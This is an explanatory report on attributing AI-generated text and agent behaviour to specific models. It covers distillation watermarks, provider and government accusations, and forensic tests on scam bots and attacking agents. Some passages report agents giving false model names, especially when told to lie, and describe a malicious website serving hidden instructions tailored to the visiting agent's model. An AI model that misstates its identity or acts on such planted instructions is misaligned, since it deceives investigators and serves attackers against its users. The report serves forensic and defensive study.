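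Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained model on the same instructions in different orders, and the better classifier told them apart 40.3% of the time. When they fine-tuned three models with different pretrained weights on those instructions in a single order, the classifier told them apart 40.8% of the time. Models with a common parent were therefore about as easy to tell apart as models without one, presumably because all had learned from the same data.

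These results exaggerate the problem in two ways. The classifiers judged one passage at a time, and a defender with thousands of passages could detect much smaller differences. Commercial developers also don't train on identical data, so the overlap between the web pages they train on should produce a weaker resemblance between their models. But the defender still needs control models trained on similar data.

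### How far students drift from their teachers

Modarres and colleagues found that distilled students can behave quite differently from their teachers, so a defender cannot rule out a model just because it behaves differently from the supposed teacher. They took three teacher–student pairs and trained a classifier to identify which of the two models had written an answer.

Accuracy was 74.56% for Llama 3.1 8B and its student Minitron 4B, and 77.94% for Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 2 2B. Both figures are higher than the highest for any pair of ordinary Llama models in the same study, about 72%. For Mistral NeMo 12B and its student Minitron 8B, accuracy was 99.62%.

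In the Mistral comparison, a classifier that used only length, layout, punctuation and repetition was right 99.31% of the time, so the two models must have presented their answers very differently. That obvious difference probably explains the result, though subtler habits could have survived despite it.

The two Minitron students are also derivatives of their teacher, because Nvidia made them by cutting parts out of it and then training what remained on its outputs. The Mistral pair therefore shows that a model can inherit another model's weights and learn from its outputs, yet still be easy to tell from it.

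Modarres and colleagues studied how finely a classifier can separate related models. Their results show that a model can differ clearly from another and still have learned from it. They didn't test whether a student resembles its teacher more than it resembles other models, which a defender would need to know.

### Looking for the teacher's watermark

A watermark can distinguish distillation from the other explanations. If a provider marks its model's text using a secret random key, another model can't acquire the mark through similar training methods or from web pages that predate it. A student model trained on enough of the marked text may pick up a faint version of the mark.

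The best earlier test looked for this by counting the tokens that the watermark favours in the suspect's answers. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, found that it often failed, especially when the teacher had been running at a low temperature. Their alternative, WM-Basin, also needs only the suspect's text:

1. The provider chooses a subject in which it thinks the suspect copied its model, such as maths, and collects the suspect's answers to questions on it.
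2. The provider's own model answers other questions on the subject, once with the real key and once with each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used for customers.
3. For each set of answers, the provider calculates how a small separate model, the probe, would have to change its weights to make those answers more likely.
4. It removes the changes that unmarked text also produces, since these come from the subject rather than the key.
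5. It ranks all 1,000 keys by how closely their remaining changes point in the same direction as the suspect's.

The p-value depends only on the real key's place in the ranking:

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / 1,000

The p-value is 0.001 if no decoy does as well as the real key, and 0.005 if four do. When the suspect's answers are unrelated to the real key, that key is equally likely to have any rank. The decoys therefore replace the control models used in other behavioural tests, and the defender doesn't have to guess which unrelated models to include.

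Chang and colleagues trained student models of 24 designs, with between 135 million and 8.2 billion parameters, on a DeepSeek model's watermarked solutions to maths problems. They trained 1,200 students for each of three versions of the watermark, which used one, two or three preceding tokens to decide which token to favour next. The table shows the share of students that each test detected at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

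| Preceding tokens used | WM-Basin | Earlier test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1.3% |

Most of the students that WM-Basin missed had failed to learn the maths. In a separate check, it flagged none of 50 students that had trained only on unmarked text. Quantizing the students to 8 bits made almost no difference to detection, which also still worked after reinforcement learning.

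The test also did no better than chance with the three-token watermark when 10% or less of the training text was marked. Once the share reached 75%, it detected over 90% of student models at a 1% false-positive rate. A few marked passages picked up from the web therefore shouldn't lead to a false accusation, but a company that mixed answers from several providers with its own data might also escape detection.

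Detection also depends on the subject of the test questions. In another trial of the one-token watermark, with student models trained on maths, the test detected all of them on problems like those they had trained on, 14% on simpler school maths and 5% on code, again at a 1% false-positive rate. A provider that guesses wrongly about which subject the suspect copied will therefore probably miss the copying.

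The simplest way to hide the mark was to keep training the student. After further fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning text, WM-Basin detected just 1% of students, the rate expected by chance. But the mark was still in their weights, and a different test, which runs the student's weights on the marked text it had learned from, detected 82%. Public weights can therefore help to prove distillation if the defender looks for the watermark instead of comparing the student with its teacher. An outsider wouldn't have the training text, but a provider that had kept its replies to the suspect's accounts might.

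None of this helps with Kimi K3, which came out in July. Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released from August 2026 onwards.

### What Anthropic's records show

The most detailed public accusation relies on evidence other than likeness. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives Anthropic's grounds for accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata (the information that accompanies each request) and details of the infrastructure they used. It added that, in some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

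| Company | Exchanges | Grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Metadata led to specific researchers at the company |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

All of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own records and those of its partners, not from how a DeepSeek, Kimi or MiniMax model behaves. The "behavioral fingerprinting systems" Anthropic mentions look for suspicious patterns in customers' requests and don't test other companies' models.

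Records like these could be strong evidence of who collected Claude's answers, and they give some indication of why. Anthropic says DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would be useful as training data. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and a company could use those grades to reward its own model during training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

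But the post includes only an approximation of one typical prompt, with no logs, addresses or account details that an outsider could check. Its totals may also be uncertain, because the laboratories reached Claude through resellers. Anthropic says one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' requests. Anthropic doesn't explain how it separated the distillation requests from the others.

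The number of exchanges also does not show how much a model learned. A company might collect millions of answers and discard most of them. But Chang and colleagues trained each student model on only 1,900 solutions, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have mattered a good deal.

### The American agencies' advisory

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) made broader accusations. It alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

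The advisory makes specific allegations about each company, for example that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. It also describes how the companies gained access to the American models, including through resellers known as "transfer stations". Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the warning signs that the agencies published, such as accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their usage limits almost immediately.

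A provider could use those signs to find collectors among its own customers, but nobody else can use them to check the claims about the six companies. The advisory's attribution section includes no logs or tests of the Chinese models' outputs to support its lists. Its only source on DeepSeek is DeepSeek's own technical report, which it cites for the cost of training. The agencies may have intelligence that they can't publish. In July, Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching between routes to American models, a claim that suggests information from somewhere other than a provider's logs.

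At least one of the lists has a problem with its dates. The advisory says that DeepSeek used 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek kept updating V3, so it could have used them for a later version, but R1 came out in early 2025 and can't have been trained on the outputs of either.

NSA, CISA and FBI make the broadest claim, that distillation is the core of these companies' development and not just a supplement. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows how much text the companies collected, but measuring how much they depended on it would require training a comparable model without the American outputs or seeing the companies' own experiments.

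### The replies, and what the accusers stand to gain

China's government has consistently rejected the accusations. The Chinese embassy called similar claims in an April 2026 White House memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Shepard (2026), in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, quotes embassy spokesperson Liu Chang calling the September advisory a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". None of the six companies immediately responded to Bloomberg's requests for comment.

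Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some researchers outside the companies were also unconvinced by the claims about Kimi K3. They pointed to the lack of evidence, and some also pointed to the model's technical innovations.

The accusers have interests in the matter. Anthropic competes with all three of the laboratories it named, and it supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In its post, it argues that much of the laboratories' rapid progress came from American models, and that people are wrong to take that progress as a sign that the restrictions don't work. The agencies issued their advisory weeks before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, and CISA's acting director warned that distillation threatened to close the gap with American companies. These interests are a reason to want evidence that others can check,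 though they don't make the claims false.

American companies have also trained models on one another's output. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that, by OpenAI's account, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had done this with OpenAI's models. Some critics called Anthropic's complaint hypocritical, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, though that has no bearing on whether the exchanges took place. The xAI case matters for behavioural tests because a model that resembles GPT may have learned from xAI's Grok instead and picked up GPT's habits second-hand.

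### Connecting the accounts to the model

A provider's logs can show who collected its model's answers, when, and what they asked for, but not what happened to the answers after they left the provider's servers. Behavioural evidence could show whether those answers, or others like them, shaped a particular model. Neither Anthropic's post nor the advisory's attribution section establishes that link, and K3's tendency to call itself Claude is too weak as evidence to establish it alone.

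A provider could prepare a more specific link by giving a suspicious group of accounts its own watermark key. If WM-Basin later found that key in a new model, the provider could connect the model to those accounts and not just to Claude. Chang and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, but they did give their students different keys, and the test picked out the right key from among 999 decoys. According to Help Net Security, the agencies suggest that providers quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers, for example by adding stylistic inconsistencies, to make the answers less useful for training. A distinctive change made only for those accounts might also show up in the student.

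Even a match with such a key would leave some doubt about who was responsible. A reseller could run the accounts and sell the answers to several developers, or a company could fine-tune a public model without knowing that its maker had trained it on Claude's text. In either case, the match would correctly show that the marked answers had reached the model. An investigator would need the developer's training records to find out who trained the model on them and whether they knew where the text came from.

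## Identifying the model behind a scam or an attack

Anthropic could name the companies it accused of distillation because it had records of their requests. The victim of a scam or a break-in usually has only the evidence the model left behind, with no API to query, no list of candidate models and little control over what the model reads.

How much an investigator can find out depends on how they came across the model. If a suspected scam bot is still replying, they can choose what to send it. If an AI agent is attacking their server, they can't talk to it, but they can control what it finds there. If all they have is an email, they can only analyse its text.

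### Talking to a suspected scam bot

In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested what an investigator can learn from ordinary conversation. They avoided the strange strings and trick questions that other methods use, because a scammer monitoring the bot might notice them and cut contact.

The investigator might want to know which base model the bot uses, or whether two bots have the same hidden configuration (base model and system prompt). Suppose one scam bot appears on WhatsApp and another on Bluesky. If both run GPT-4o mini, that is weak evidence of a connection, because many people use that model. If both also have the same system prompt, the same people may well be running them.

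White and colleagues built bots from six base models and 40 system prompts. A "detective" model chatted with them about 70 topics, such as returning a damaged item or persuading a friend to donate to charity, producing 240,000 transcripts. A classifier using word choice, punctuation and sentence length identified the base model 98% of the time from a few turns of conversation. It could usually tell apart even two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. But this was a closed-set test, meaning the classifier only had to choose among the six base models. The test conversations also appear to have come from the same bots as the training ones, so a scammer's unfamiliar instructions might lower the accuracy.

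A classifier can also recognise known system prompts, but it needs about 1,000 labelled conversations for each combination of model and prompt, and scammers write their own prompts and change them often. White and colleagues therefore trained a second model to judge whether two conversations came from the same model and prompt, without identifying either. They trained it on 15 system prompts and tested it on five others. In every non-matching pair, the bots had the same base model and differed only in their system prompts.

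| Conversations per bot | AUC | Matches caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 23% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 67% |
| 50 | 0.94 | 90% |

The figures in the last column may be optimistic. The paper also gives less favourable figures, in which using 50 conversations detects 76% of matches at a false-positive rate of 7.3%.

An auditor could easily hold 50 conversations with a company's customer service bot. For scammers, White and colleagues think three to five is more realistic, and police might have only one from each account. Suppose police have one conversation from each of 1,000 scam accounts, run by 100 gangs with ten accounts each. That makes 499,500 possible pairs, of which 4,500 belong to the same gang. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test would find about 1,030 of these matches and wrongly link about 4,950 other pairs, so about one link in six would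 be correct. The links could help police decide which accounts to examine together, but they aren't evidence that one gang runs any particular pair.

A scammer could try to evade the test by having another model rewrite every reply. In a trial with one base model, this lowered the AUC by 0.10, but pooling ten conversations per bot brought it back to 0.94.

Moving the same instructions to a different model may work better. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, in which a company suspects a rival of copying its system prompt. They ask both services the same questions and check whether the rival's answers are closer to the company's than answers produced with an unrelated prompt are. The AUC was 0.876 when both services used the same model and averaged 0.725 when they didn't. On one task with very short answers, adding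 one sentence asking for a formal tone cut the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547. Chen and colleagues say their method is for verifying a suspicion, not for discovering copies.

### Tests on real chatbots and scammers

White and colleagues also tried their matching method on five airlines' customer service assistants. They removed the airlines' names and disguised destinations and flight details so that the method couldn't rely on them. The AUC was 0.867 for single comparisons and 0.927 when they pooled 50. This is encouraging, but five assistants is a small sample.

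The evidence on scammers is weaker. It comes from conversations between a simulated victim and suspected scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp. The AUC for telling whether two conversations came from the same account was 0.96, but much of that came from accounts repeating scripted messages. Without these messages, the AUC fell to 0.81 (0.87 in the paper's introduction).

Nobody knows which of these accounts used AI. A human scammer also has a recognisable way of writing, so the result shows that the method can link conversations from one account, but not that it can recognise a scammer's hidden system prompt. White and colleagues also couldn't test whether they had identified the base models correctly, because real scammers don't disclose them.

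### Watching an attacking agent

When an AI agent attacks a company's server, the company usually sees only the requests the agent sends and the commands it runs on the server. Occasionally, the attacker exposes more by mistake. In a campaign that Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 reported in July 2026, the attacker had left session logs and configuration files exposed. They showed that the model was DeepSeek and that its harness, the software through which it acts, was Hermes Agent.

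*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for defenders who don't have the attacker's files. The defender sets up a honeypot, a decoy server that holds fake passwords and keys. To get them, the attacking AI agent has to do something that helps identify it. For instance, the decoy may ask for the name of the model making the request and a written reason for each change, as a real company's system might.

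The agent may then name its model, and its written reasons also reveal the model's style. To compare styles, the defender counts short sequences of characters in the agent's text and finds the known model with the most similar counts. The harness leaves other traces. For example, it often sets how long the agent waits for a slow command, so the defender can delay a reply and see when the agent gives up.

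Pasquini and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6, Kimi K3 and two versions of DeepSeek V4. The agents were given seven kinds of task, such as finding vulnerabilities, collecting passwords and copying sensitive data. The stated name was correct in 84% to 90% of runs, depending on the decoy. Writing style alone identified the model 36% to 54% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. Using the stated name where it looked valid and the style otherwise gave 90% to 92% accuracy.

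Most of this success therefore comes from agents naming their own models. Even without instructions to lie, agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs, often that of an old model. Thirteen of the 15 models claimed at some point to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pasquini and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring a list of common false names and accepting the first plausible name that remained.

The model name an agent gives is unreliable when the attacker tells the agent to lie. That instruction reduced the share of runs in which the stated name was correct from 95% to 8%. Writing style still identified the model 77% of the time, compared with 81% without the instruction, but this trial covered only six models and one kind of task.

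Pasquini and colleagues suggest accepting the name an agent gives only if the defender has samples of that model's writing. This raised the combined accuracy from 8% to 79%, but all three false names in the trial belonged to models the defender had no samples of. If an attacker told the agent to claim to be one of the 15 known models, the defender would still accept the lie.

Like LLMmap, the style comparison always picks the closest known model, even when the real model is new. A stated name can identify a new model, but the attacker may have made the name up.

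Identifying the harness was easier. Fixed rules identified the right one out of four candidates in 92% of runs. This could help a defender recognise a repeat attacker, but anyone can use a popular harness.

### Watching an agent browse

Websites can collect similar evidence from agents that click through their pages. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer questions using Wikipedia and shop on Amazon while a script recorded their clicks, scrolls, key presses and timing. The tasks were harmless, but a site could record a fraudulent agent in the same way.

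The classifier's average F1 score was between 0.73 and 0.79 on the four sets of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. F1 combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. Scores for individual models ranged from 0.45 to 0.97. The classifier needed a fairly long visit, since its average F1 was 0.27 after ten recorded events and 0.72 after 100.

The results were much worse when the model wasn't on the list. Lugoloobi and colleagues left out one model at a time and measured how well the classifier could recognise its visits as unfamiliar. The AUC was above about 0.60 for most models, but ranged from 0.38 to 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite was one of the easiest models to identify when it was on the list, but when it was left out, its AUC was below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks. This means the classifier tended to rate its visits as more familiar than those of models it had been trained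 on.

Changing the harness also defeated the classifier. In a test with six models, the average F1 was about 0.8 when the training and test visits used the same harness. When they used different ones, it fell to between 0.10 and 0.21, about the same as guessing. Training on visits from both harnesses raised it to between 0.74 and 0.81, but an investigator can do that only if they know which harness the attacker used and can run it themselves. Identifying models by writing style worked much better across harnesses in Pasquini and colleagues' tests, where an unfamiliar harness lowered the score by at most four percentage points.

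### When only the text remains

An investigator who has only a scam email can look for a watermark, if the model's owner planted one, or compare the email's wording with that of known models. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach with a method called ATLAS. It adapts a language model to imitate each of five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama), then finds the imitation that gives the text's tokens the highest probabilities.

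A single unusual word could dominate this comparison, so ATLAS limits the influence of each token. Suppose there are only two families and the text has five tokens. The imitation of family A gives four of them a probability of 0.5, while B's gives them 0.3. For the fifth, A's gives 0.001 and B's gives 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities would favour B by about 13 to 1 because of that one token. In a simplified version of ATLAS, each family's score for a token is its probability divided by the other family's, with a maximum of 1:

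A = (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.01) / 5 ≈ 0.80

B = (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 1) / 5 = 0.68

A now wins, because it fits most of the text better.

Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on texts of 90 to 220 words, about the length of a short email. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| What differs from the training texts | ATLAS | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Subject and system prompt | 98.0% | 95.3% |
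| Model version | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| All of these | 74.3% | 65.3% |

The last row is the closest to a real investigation, since a scammer may use a recent model with unusual instructions. The scammer may also edit the text. In Modarres and colleagues' test of eight models, accuracy fell from 81% to 72% when another model paraphrased each answer in full.

Even the last row applies only if one of the five families wrote the text, so it doesn't cover an email from a DeepSeek or Qwen model. Distillation causes another problem. Ko and colleagues found that ATLAS correctly identified the teacher of every distilled model they tried. That is useful for investigating distillation, but an email written by a student model could lead an investigator to the teacher's developer, which wasn't involved.

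### What an investigator can do with a name

If the email came from a closed model, its provider may have records of the account, the payment and the requests. Given the email and its date, the provider could search its logs for the same text. A match would be far stronger evidence than the result of a 74% accurate classifier. Investigators would then need the classifier only to choose which provider to ask first. There are few large providers of closed models, so investigators with the legal power to demand records might ask them all. They should ask quickly, before the logs are deleted.

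The records may not lead to the scammer. An account can be stolen or registered under a false name. It can also belong to a reseller that sends many customers' requests through it, and the investigator then has to ask the reseller for its records, if it kept any.

Identifying an open-weight model may not help an investigator trace the attacker. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computer, and its developer has no record of what they do with it. If the attacker rents the model from a hosting company, that company may have logs, but the investigator can't tell from the model's name which company it was. DeepSeek publishes the weights of many of its models and also sells access to them, so an investigator who has identified a DeepSeek model still doesn't know whether any provider has records of the attack.

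This may be a common problem with cyberattacks. Pasquini and colleagues could test only a few closed models because the most capable ones refuse to carry out attacks. They used Claude Opus 5 through a special access programme for security work. Criminals face the same refusals, which gives them a reason to choose open-weight models.

Identifying the model doesn't identify the person responsible, or even their country. People all over the world use DeepSeek, so its presence in an attack isn't evidence that the attacker is Chinese. Matching two hidden configurations can bring an investigator closer to a particular group, because fewer people share a system prompt than a model. But several gangs could buy the same ready-made scam bot, and one gang could use several prompts.

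Identifying the model can still be useful when there is nobody to arrest. Its developer can look for the weakness in its safeguards that let it take part, and defenders can test their systems against it. Over many incidents, defenders can also track which models attackers prefer. An occasional wrong identification matters less for this tracking than for an accusation.

### Privacy and help for attackers

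The same methods could expose people who have done nothing wrong. White and colleagues warn that a personalised assistant's system prompt may be distinctive enough to identify its user. If someone used the same assistant to write under their real name and to post anonymously about their employer, a method that matches hidden configurations could link the anonymous posts to their name.

White and colleagues therefore want investigators to use their method only on commercial services and suspected large-scale abuse. They recommend checking each target beforehand, removing personal information before storing a conversation, stopping if the replies reveal someone's private history, and recording the reason for every investigation. These rules are sensible, but investigators can use the method without following them.

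Attackers can use attribution methods to choose their targets. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that a malicious website could identify the model behind a visitor's agent and show it hidden instructions known to work on that model. Other visitors would see a normal page, so an auditor using a different model might never find the attack. A site could also give an expensive model confusing pages that make it use more tokens, which its user pays for.

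An attacker can act on much weaker evidence than an investigator. If a website misidentifies a model and the site's hidden instructions fail, the attacker loses almost nothing, but an investigator who names the wrong model may accuse the wrong company. An average F1 of 0.75 could therefore be good enough for the attacker.

The two defences that Lugoloobi and colleagues tried gave little lasting protection. Adding random delays between an agent's actions made the agent much harder to identify, but training the classifier on delayed visits restored most of its performance. Telling every agent to follow the same browsing procedure cut the classifier's average F1 from 0.92 to 0.44 in a test with four models, but training the classifier on these visits raised its score to 0.96.
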